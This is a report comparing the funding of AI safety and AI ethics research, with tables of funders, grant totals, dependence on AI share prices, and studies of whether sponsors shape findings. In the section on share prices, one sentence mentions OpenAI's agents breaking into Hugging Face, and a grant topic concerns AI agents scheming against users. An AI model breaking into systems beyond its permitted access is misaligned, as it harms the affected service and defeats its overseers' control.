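Two other European funds had larger funding plans for 2026 than the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Schmidt Sciences. The Swiss non-profit Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million, though its causes include animal welfare and democracy as well as AI. The Astralis Foundation, based in the UK and Sweden, had raised or directed more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by the end of the year. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

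### Company-backed funds and governments

AI companies also fund outside research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body. The fund totaled a little over $10 million, some of it from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. Topics included detecting AI agents that scheme against their users and testing whether AI could help someone attack computer networks. The fund appears to be winding down, and Manifund found no new recipients in 2026.

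The Alignment Project is larger and is run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of that. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and public agencies in the UK, Canada and Australia.

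More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. The institute asked 101 for full proposals and chose 60 to fund. One grant pays the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to study what rules and incentives would make AI systems behave as intended, and another pays the non-profit LawZero to build an AI system that makes its reasoning easier to inspect. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection.

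In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a joint programme called AI Forge, with help from the government's centre for AI standards. It pays universities for research on understanding, controlling and testing AI systems. Its second round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Twenty such awards would cost $30 million, about 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026.

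In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that government safety institutes had struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy could pay for expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He has an obvious interest in that view, but the sums available from the British and American programmes support it.

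Some companies give computing power instead of cash. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing power over five years for UK safety and security research on AI agents. Nvidia calculated that value itself, and researchers cannot use computing power to pay salaries.

### What companies spend on their own researchers

These totals exclude the safety teams inside AI companies, where most safety research happens, according to Longterm Wiki. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but he gives no figure, and the companies do not publish most of this spending.

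Even a published figure for a company's safety spending would need careful reading. Training a chatbot to refuse to help with a nerve agent is safety work, but it is also part of finishing a product that the company could not otherwise sell. The company might count the cost of the whole training run as safety spending, or only the cost of the researchers who designed the test. Computing power is just as hard to account for, as shown by OpenAI's reportedly unkept promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. It therefore makes little sense to add company spending to the grants, though it may be the larger sum.

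### Adding up the grants

Manifund's table of grants looks like this, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring material since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit covering several causes |
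| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Its plan for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private information |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, extended to December |
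| GTR AI Safety Fund, in Berlin | not given | 10 | A multi-year promise, averaged |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, extended to December |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left by its predecessor |
| **Sum of the rows** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The sums overstate funding for the work they cover, partly because they include some dollars twice. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund passed $1.75 million through Manifund's platform in 2025, and each organisation has its own row. The predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund had about $2.8 million set aside for existing applicants and is spending most of it through Lightcone Commons. Manifund acknowledges this double counting and thinks it does not change the overall picture. These cases support that view, since they come to at most a few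 per cent of the total.

Adding up recipients' announcements creates the same problem on a larger scale, because a dollar can appear in three organisations' totals before anyone uses it for research. The research group FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its backers included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, which had itself received money from Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI also makes grants to other researchers out of $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page.

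Forecasts and wider causes inflate the 2026 total far more. Suppose we keep Coefficient's $1 billion but use firmer figures for the others:

- $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which is what it was close to approving in June;
- $60 million for Astralis, which is what it had reached by August;
- $25 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is the estimate in Manifund's own grants database;
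- last year's level for Longview and Macroscopic;
- nothing for BlueDot, because some of its money is already in Coefficient's row.

The recount lowers the 2026 sum from $1.85 billion to about $1.46 billion, which is still more than twice the 2025 total. It also shows the field depending on Coefficient for 69% of its 2026 funding, close to the 72% in Manifund's table for 2025. Manifund's table puts Coefficient's 2026 share at 54%, but nearly all of that drop rests on other funders' plans and estimates.

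The table also omits some funding. It has no 2025 figure for Astralis and no rows for government programmes or the Future of Life Institute, which listed eight grants worth $7.08 million for 2025. Coefficient's 2025 figure excludes its unlisted grants. If we subtract all $85 million of the catastrophic-risk fund and add something for these gaps, a reasonable but imprecise estimate for 2025 is about half a billion dollars.

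### How much depends on the price of AI shares

Many of the people who pay for AI safety research also own, or have owned, shares in AI companies. Anthropic named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic as investors when it announced its $124 million funding round in 2021. So four of the funders in the table have had links to Anthropic's shareholders since its first year.

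Coefficient's present giving does not seem to depend mainly on Anthropic stock. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more in Good Ventures, and put the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million. They had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle early that year so that any large profit would go to charity. They own no part of OpenAI. Since October 2026, Coefficient's policy has been to give any shares it gets by investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default.

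Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the assets available to Good Ventures had risen by about half since the end of 2023. In July 2026 it said that much of the future money it was counting on for growth, from Good Ventures and others, depended on the price of "extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive. It decided to spend faster anyway, hoping that other donors would take over later.

Many of those donors would come from Anthropic, whose seven founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that each pledge would be worth about $5.4 billion, and all seven $37.8 billion, at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. It relies on a Forbes estimate that each founder owns about 1.8% of Anthropic. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) Because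 the founders pledged a share of their wealth rather than a fixed amount, the pledges would fall to about $19 billion if Anthropic's value halved.

They also have to turn shares into cash. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth for the first time, but a stock market listing would allow much larger sales. In early September both Anthropic and OpenAI still planned to list before the end of the year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give around $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That money would go to every kind of cause, but even 5% of it would give AI safety $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give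 in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation is in a different position because it spends so little of what it owns. If OpenAI's value halved, the foundation would still hold over $80 billion, enough to give $1 billion a year for decades. But it would have difficulty selling shares without pushing the price down further.

Charities in effective altruism lost a major funder in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and the Future Fund, which had promised grants to many of them, collapsed with it. Some charities later had to return grants because the money came from fraud. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at the non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that donations from Anthropic employees would be safer in this respect, because nobody could reclaim gifts made from honestly earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. But a group that had hired staff in expectation of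 further donations could still struggle to pay them if the donations stopped.

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Alina Maria Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and is funded largely by Coefficient's grants. The claim is too strong for Redwood today, since most of the Moskovitz fortune behind those grants comes from Facebook, but it fairly describes the money that Coefficient expects next.

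If AI shares fall, funding for AI safety may fall with them. A slump could mean that the technology has stalled and the danger has receded, but a price war or cheap rival models could also wipe out profits while the systems kept improving. Safety researchers would then have less money and just as much to do. Redwood's two-year grant and Epoch AI's three-year one would carry them through a short slump, but organisations on yearly grants would have to start cutting staff within months.

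## Who pays for AI ethics research

Companies, rich individuals, science agencies and foundations pay for AI ethics research, mostly a few million dollars at a time. No donor is as dominant in the field as Coefficient Giving is in AI safety. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, made by far the largest pledge in October 2025, promising $500 million over five years, though much of that money will go to things other than research.

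### Gifts from companies and a financier

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich (TUM) $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Quiñonero Candela (2019), in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, called this an initial grant and named safety, privacy, fairness and transparency as subjects for the institute.

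Christoph Lütge, the business ethicist who was to lead the Facebook-funded institute, said the written terms left him "entirely free" to choose the research, according to Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. Lütge planned to hire doctoral students and postdocs on temporary contracts, rather than permanent professors, so that the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant. Bavaria's science ministry told the state parliament that it did not have the text of the contract, and passed on the university's assurance that Facebook had set no conditions.

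TUM's Institute for Ethics in AI (IEAI) opened in October 2019. EuroTech Universities' *TUM opens new institute for ethics in AI* (2019) put Facebook's gift at €6.5 million. The institute has outlasted Facebook's five years of funding and now gets its money from companies, research agencies, the university and the Bavarian government. It lists Meta (Facebook's present name), IBM, Fujitsu and the insurer Munich Re among its "past and current" supporters but doesn't say which of them still pay. The site menu on IEAI's *Newsletter* page includes a 2026 edition of its conference, the Responsible AI Forum.

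Amazon paid for research through a government agency. In 2019 the company and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) set up a joint programme on fairness in AI, and each planned to give about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Amazon had no part in choosing the projects. People who worked for Amazon could join a project only if their main job was elsewhere, for instance as a professor, and they took part in that role.

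NSF announced awards in 2020, 2021 and 2022. For the last round, NSF (2021) expected to make 10 to 12 awards of $600,000 to $1 million each. The smallest planned award was more than five times what the agency had given the Andersons' machine ethics project in 2005. NSF ultimately chose 13 projects and promised them up to $9.5 million in total. Researchers at Bowling Green State University studied the risk scores that juvenile courts use, a Columbia team worked on fair auctions and prices, and one at Illinois worked on speech recognition for a wider range of speakers.

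Every project needed a computer scientist in charge and had to contribute something new to computing. NSF suggested, for example, proving mathematically that certain definitions of fairness contradict each other. A purely legal study of who is responsible for a wrong decision would not have qualified.

The programme ended after its third round, and NSF has archived it. Awards made in 2022 for up to three years would normally have ended in 2025. The programme left finished projects but no lasting institute like the one in Munich. The award budgets on NSF's website leave out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so they understate the programme's total funding.

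Other company money is harder to classify. Parviainen writes in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* that Google gave Oxford University at least £17 million in the 2010s, but that most of it paid for technical research and only some for work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute. Companies also sponsor the field's conferences. For $75,000, the organisers of the 2023 FAccT conference would thank a company at the opening and closing sessions and display its logo.

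A gift from Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone, funded the creation of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The university announced the £150 million gift in June 2019. It was mainly for a building to bring Oxford's humanities departments together, which also houses the institute, a library and a concert hall, so only part of the money counts as AI ethics funding. Schwarzman made the gift personally, not through a technology company, but Blackstone has since invested heavily in data centres, so he too now has a large stake in the growth of AI.

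### Public grants and the American cuts

Governments seldom give AI ethics its own budget. In 2019, members of the German parliament asked the federal government about Facebook's gift to TUM. In its reply, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, the government pointed to €500 million for the national AI strategy and to the publicly funded Weizenbaum Institute, which studies the digital society more broadly. The €500 million was planned spending on AI as a whole over several years, and most of it was not meant for ethics.

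In the United States, public money for the field became much less secure in April 2025. NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) states that the agency ended awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice and misinformation. AI remained a priority. NSF would still support research on characteristics such as race and sex if they were intrinsic to the research question and the work fitted the agency's priorities. An audit like *Gender Shades* might qualify, since it has to compare groups, but a researcher planning one could no longer be confident that it would.

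Some of the cancelled projects were in AI ethics or close to it. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research* mentions projects to help people recognise AI-generated fakes and one by Casey Fiesler, at the University of Colorado Boulder, to correct misconceptions about AI. Another computer scientist had been studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. That description fits "Bias Reduction in Medical Information", a University of Connecticut project from the last round of the Amazon programme, though the newspaper does not identify the grant.

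Early reports disagreed about the size of the cuts. The Trump administration's cost-cutting office, DOGE, claimed 402 cancelled grants worth $233 million, while Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reported about 430 worth $328 million. DOGE did not say how much of its $233 million researchers had already spent. That matters because NSF may save only $300,000 by cancelling a $900,000 grant two-thirds of the way through.

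Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancelled federal grants, reports in its *NSF grant data update* (2026) that the NSF grants still cancelled in June 2026 had $762.46 million unspent when NSF first disrupted them. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* gives a combined total of about $3 billion for NSF and the National Institutes of Health, from more than 3,800 cancelled or frozen grants. These totals cover every field of science, and AI ethics can account for only a small part of them.

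Court orders have restored some grants, but not always for long. *New NSF terminations* (Grant Witness, 2026) reports that 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, were suspended in April 2026, including two that NSF had cancelled in 2025 and then restored under a court order. Such suspensions do not appear in public grant records, and NSF had not updated its own list of cancelled grants since June 2025, so nobody outside the agency can say how much public money for AI ethics research remains.

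### Foundations before Humanity AI

American foundations had pooled money for this field once before, in January 2017, when a group of donors announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. The fund's two main academic partners were the MIT Media Lab, where Joy Buolamwini was then working on *Gender Shades*, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

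European donors also pool money through the European AI & Society Fund, which has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to public interest groups in 27 countries, according to the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. These groups try to influence policy and hold companies and governments to account, so research is only part of what the fund pays for.

### What Humanity AI has promised

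The Omidyar Network also helped start Humanity AI, which it co-chairs with the MacArthur Foundation. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) names the other members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. They chose five areas: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

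The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) explains that each member foundation has to make grants in only one of the group's five areas. The Mellon Foundation, which supports the arts and humanities, could therefore keep its promise by funding efforts to protect artists' work from copying, without ever paying for a study of biased software.

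Humanity AI's members make "aligned" grants from their own budgets and contribute to a pooled fund managed by a separate charity, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The MacArthur Foundation described the $500 million as driving new investments across the members' portfolios, but neither its announcement nor the Omidyar Network's shows how much each member will contribute. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell a new grant from one that a foundation would have made anyway and now counts towards Humanity AI.

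The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists grants of $2 million each to three recipients: the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank; the London School of Economics, for a forum on AI and social science; and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, for work on national security. Smaller grants support journalism about AI and research on its effects on jobs.

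### The first pooled grants

Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants on 12 May 2026, the date given in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The headline figure combined $8 million in grants with $10 million set aside for an open call later in the year. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the recipients:

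| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Society, for a project called AI Civics | $3,000,000 | Give communities a voice in how AI is made and used, starting with events in public libraries |
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | $500,000 | Connect researchers who work with communities |
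| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Joint research by academics, campaigners, companies and media |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Policy analysis and public discussion |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Advocacy for civil rights and liberties |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for harms from AI and other digital technology |
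| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Equip journalists to report on AI |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance on AI for colleges, especially poorer ones |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Hold technology companies accountable for their economic effects |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art and technology about how people remember |

Ford counts 12 organisations, presumably because the Digital Public Library of America is a partner in the library events. DAIR is the institute Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

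Research accounts for a small part of the listed grants. Ford mentions research or researchers in its descriptions of three recipients: AI Now, DAIR and the Partnership on AI. Their grants total $1.5 million of the $8 million, or $2 million including the policy analysis at the Council on Foreign Relations. The true share may be higher, since groups like Data & Society also do research, though Humanity AI gave Data & Society this grant for public participation.

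In July, Omidyar Network announced that Beth Goldberg, who had spent eight years at Google's Jigsaw unit, would be Humanity AI's first executive director (*Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*, 2026). On 10 September, Humanity AI (2026) opened the promised call, inviting American non-profits to apply for the $10 million by 21 October. This round covers education, labour and culture, but not democracy or security. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last up to three years, so the money could pay for as few as ten projects or more than 130.

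Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires applicants to show that the people most affected by AI are directing the work. For example, workers might organise for enforceable rules on AI in their workplace, or artists might campaign against a system that uses their work. The call also invites audits and tests of AI systems, but it excludes projects that are primarily research and do not advance "community leadership and action", so *Gender Shades* might not have qualified.

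### How the totals compare

The sources with a clear time span give these yearly averages:

| Source | Total | Period | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's gift to TUM | $7.5 million | Five years from 2019 | $1.5 million |
| NSF and Amazon | About $20 million planned | Three yearly rounds | About $6.7 million |
| European AI & Society Fund | €13.6 million | Since 2020 | €2 million to €3 million |
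| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged | Five years from late 2025 | $100 million |

Coefficient's listed AI grants for 2025 totaled between $324 million and $409 million. This one AI safety donor gave three to four times what ten foundations together plan to give in an average year. If Coefficient reaches its forecast of $1 billion for 2026, it will give ten times their planned yearly average.

However, that ratio compares grants Coefficient has committed to with Humanity AI's $100 million, which is one-fifth of the total it has promised. The first pooled grants, the open call and MacArthur's own list come to $28 million. The other nine members may also have made many aligned grants, but without a joint list nobody can check whether Humanity AI is on track to keep its promise.

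Humanity AI's aims extend beyond research, so counting its whole pledge overstates funding for AI ethics research. If research received the same share of the whole pledge as of the first $8 million, it would get about $19 million to $25 million a year, and Coefficient's 2025 grants would be 13 to 22 times as large. But Coefficient's total also includes training, conferences and career grants, so it would be unfair to exclude non-research spending from Humanity AI's side alone. A looser definition of AI ethics can also raise the estimate of its funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy mentions another group of donors, including the Gates Foundation, that will spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for people such as public defenders and social workers. That is about $67 million a year, but many readers would not call this work research on the harm AI does.

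Funding for AI ethics is also hard to identify. A university may pay for a philosopher of AI out of its general budget, and a foundation may classify a study of hiring software under civil rights or labour. Manifund could build its table of AI safety funders because there are few and most describe their grants as AI safety. Nobody keeps a comparable register for AI ethics, so a total compiled from announcements will miss grants with other labels.

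The largest missing item may be what companies pay their own staff. Microsoft counted 400 responsible AI staff in 2024. If each cost the company $200,000 a year and spent half their time on this work, Microsoft would be spending $40 million a year on it, more than Humanity AI is publicly known to have given so far. The assumptions about cost and time are only illustrative, because companies do not publish their ethics payrolls. They do not publish most of their spending on safety staff either, so counting both might widen the gap or close it.

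Even so, unseen grants probably would not close the funding gap between AI ethics and AI safety. To match Coefficient's 2025 grants, donors other than Humanity AI would have to supply at least another $224 million a year, more than thirty times what NSF and Amazon together planned to spend. Coefficient's grants are only part of the AI safety total. Outside grants for AI safety seem to exceed those for AI ethics, but an exact ratio is of little use.

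### Money that serves both fields

Some grants could be classified as either safety or ethics funding. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety funder, has made a grant to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring the two subjects together and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The grant is safety funding if classified by donor, but part of it is ethics funding if classified by what the recipient does. Only the association's accounts could show how much.

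MacArthur's $2 million for AI Now's work on national security is also hard to classify as either ethics or safety funding. AI Now is best known for criticising the power of technology companies and the harm their products do today. But a study of AI in weapons or intelligence could cover both civilians wrongly targeted by a faulty system this year and the danger of letting more capable systems control the use of force.

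Humanity AI's members describe "security" in slightly different ways. MacArthur gives the examples of driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which are common subjects in AI ethics. The Omidyar Network mentions risks to critical sectors such as energy. A project to protect a power grid from AI-assisted attack could count towards Humanity AI's pledge, while the OpenAI Foundation would classify it as AI resilience and a tracker might include it in the safety total.

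Ethics and safety funding overlap most in technical research. One of the last projects that NSF funded with Amazon was a Duke University effort to build an interpretable AI system for the care of critically ill patients. Its funding counts as ethics money because it came from a programme on fairness. AI Forge, NSF's newer programme with DARPA, pays for similar research but is counted as safety funding.

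## Whether funders shape the research they pay for

A funder can shape research through selection, which means choosing to pay researchers who already hold a certain view, without asking anyone to change their work. Suppose a company that sells hiring software can fund five researchers and ten apply. Five think better testing can fix the software's bias, and five think employers should stop using it. If the company picks the five who favour testing, more papers on testing will appear and fewer on bans, even though nobody has changed their mind. It would be influence if a researcher who favoured a ban took the money and then came to favour testing.

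Critics of company funding in AI ethics and donor funding in AI safety often treat evidence that funders select researchers who already agree with them as proof that the money influences what researchers conclude. Most of the measurements are counts of who takes the money, which show neither selection nor influence.

### What companies might get from paying for ethics

The best-known accusation comes from Rodrigo Ochigame, a former student researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, which was a main partner in the AI ethics fund that American donors set up in 2017. In "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'", published in The Intercept in December 2019, Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted the whole subject of AI ethics to avoid restrictive laws.

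Ochigame described three ways a government could respond to a controversial technology: leave companies to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict or ban it. For a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, this might mean a code of conduct for its makers, a compulsory bias test, or a law against using it in court. Companies can accept the code and the test. In Ochigame's account, they pay academics to work on "ethical AI" because the work keeps discussion on how to improve such programs and away from whether courts should use them at all.

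If that is right, researchers with company money should call for bans less often than similar researchers without it, and lawmakers who listen to them should pass weaker laws. The essay rests on testimony and argument and makes neither comparison. *Gender Shades* is an awkward case for it, because Joy Buolamwini was at the Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft when they published the paper, and campaigners for restrictions on facial recognition soon relied on it. The EU has since banned some uses of AI outright. Ochigame could answer that the bans would have been wider without the companies' efforts. That may be true, but the same could be said of any law short of a total ban.

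*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection that reprints Ochigame's essay, focuses more on what happens inside universities. Governments have cut public funding and pushed academics to find money elsewhere. Companies under criticism have money and want the credibility of independent scholars. By funding them, a company gets a reputation for taking ethics seriously, and the academic gets a salary, status and perhaps a new degree course to teach. No bribery is involved, but researchers end up financially dependent on the firms they are supposed to hold to account.

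The editors' evidence is mostly Australian. The main national award for early-career researchers there goes to about 17% of applicants, and ministers have sometimes interfered with the results. The editors' own project began with a public grant of A$9,000, and they admit that AI ethics attracted them partly because it was so easy to get funded. This slightly complicates their case, because no company paid them. A subject can also become fashionable with public funders, and academics will drift towards it for the same reasons.

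Their account would be much weaker if companies gained no credibility from sponsorship, or if researchers in well-funded public universities turned out to depend on company money just as much. Researchers' conclusions are harder to use as a test, because a company can gain credibility by funding a scholar who keeps criticising it, and funding a few critics may even make it more credible.

### Counting who takes the money

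In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made the first widely cited count of AI professors who had received money from large technology companies. They looked up the research funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Among the AI faculty whose funding they could trace, more than half had received such money. The paper compares the companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades financing scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

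That share is large, and it matters for governments that want disinterested advice. But many professors do not publish their funding, so the share among all faculty could be higher or lower. A professor who received one small company award years ago also counts the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on a company. And the Abdallas did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded, so their count is not evidence that the conclusions differ. That suspicion comes from the comparison with tobacco.

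*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites earlier research in which 59% of leading-journal papers on AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. This figure has a similar problem, because a paper with nine independent authors and one former Google intern could count towards it.

Gnewuch and Ruas's own, much larger study covered 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, published between 1998 and 2022, and used the acknowledgements to identify who funded each. They counted a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded an average of 10%, public bodies and non-profits funded 51%, and the remaining 39% named no funder.

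The 10% figure probably understates companies' presence. Authors who work for Google may not mention their salaries in the acknowledgements, so their papers can look unfunded. Gnewuch and Ruas accept that acknowledgements give a lower bound, but they prefer them because they show direct payment for a particular paper, while an author's employer may have had nothing to do with it. Their category also includes companies of any size, although their title suggests only the giants.

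In the study, 12% of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited each other somewhat more than expected and tended to cite recent work. Company money could be giving research more reach, but it could just as well be that companies pick strong teams or that more computing power produces better results. Citation data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study covers ten general conferences in fields such as computer vision and language processing, but not FAccT or AIES, so it shows the extent of company funding for AI research and very little about AI ethics.

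In a 2022 paper, Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft examined what they called corporate capture of the FAccT conference. Their example was a 2021 FAccT paper that audited pymetrics, a start-up whose software recommends job candidates. The company had paid for the audit, and some of its employees were co-authors. The academic auditors had disclosed this, but Young and colleagues thought disclosure was not enough. They argued that computing researchers should worry about such funding, as medical researchers have learned to do when a manufacturer pays for the test of its own drug. They also objected that FAccT gave little room to people harmed by algorithms.

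One audit cannot show that money changed a result, and the auditors may have been right about the software. But peer reviewers at FAccT, the field's main conference, accepted a study whose subject had paid for it and helped write it. FAccT also published the criticism, and Phan and colleagues point out that it has devoted whole sessions to papers on its own values and sponsorship. In 2021, it suspended Google as a sponsor after Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs there. A captured conference would probably not do that, though a conference that can find other sponsors can afford to suspend one.

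### Where money has changed findings

The best evidence that funding is associated with different findings comes from outside AI. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites several examples. Studies paid for by makers of drugs and medical devices report greater effectiveness than other studies do. Scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely to find that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. Reviews by researchers with soft-drink industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity.

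These comparisons work because many teams asked the same question. When forty studies test whether a drug lowers blood pressure, a reviewer can sort them by funder and see whether the answers differ. AI ethics has few questions of this kind. One researcher audits a face classifier, another interviews engineers and a third writes about what fairness means, so their findings can't be compared in this way.

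Even in medicine, a difference in findings does not prove that anyone gave way to pressure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how one can arise without pressure, through what they call industrial selection. A company looks at a varied group of honest scientists, funds those whose methods and opinions already suit it, and does not interfere with their work. The money lets these scientists publish more, their publications win them better posts, and their approach comes to look mainstream. Companies can also fund sound research on a different cause of the same harm, as Coca-Cola did with studies of lack of exercise as a cause of obesity.

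Funders can also affect findings through the design of a study, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. Researchers often call a result statistically significant if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Meta used a looser threshold of 10% in a study of whether its platform benefits well-being. A study of the 2020 American election, which Meta carried out with outside academics, found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes the researchers had tested. They reported no significant effect, though the result would have been significant under the threshold used in the well-being study.

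The correction was good practice, because a team that tests enough outcomes will find an effect by chance. Its use therefore doesn't prove that anybody chose a strict test to hide a harm. But the company was involved in both studies, and two defensible standards led to opposite conclusions, which shows how much the choice of standard can affect a finding.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a stronger case about research that companies never publish. Leaked documents from Meta describe internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health. Four employees later told Congress that the company had deleted evidence about children's safety in virtual reality, and that its lawyers had advised staff not to collect some of it. Meta says that any deletions protected children's privacy. If the employees are right, Meta directly influenced what evidence its own staff collected and kept. This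 tells us less about how funding affects a professor with a grant, who can usually publish without permission. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also chose examples to support their argument, rather than sampling studies of AI and comparing them by funder.

### Funded critics and scarce money

People who defend company funding point to critics who accepted it. Gebru criticised her employer's technology at both Microsoft and Google, with very different results. So funded researchers can criticise their funders, but may face consequences for doing so.

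Such cases show that company money does not always silence people. They are little help in estimating how often it does, because a researcher who quietly drops a critical project leaves no paper to count. Neither side in the argument knows how many projects never started.

Another defence is that researchers have no other source of funding. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human participants, and interviewed 17 of them. The researchers broadly agreed that such work was valuable, but time, funding and access to participants were among the main obstacles to doing it. Simulations and standard tests are cheaper, so a shortage of money affects the choice of method even when no donor expresses a preference. The study recruited mainly through one conference, and nearly all the researchers who took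 part were in North America and Europe, so the shortage may be worse elsewhere.

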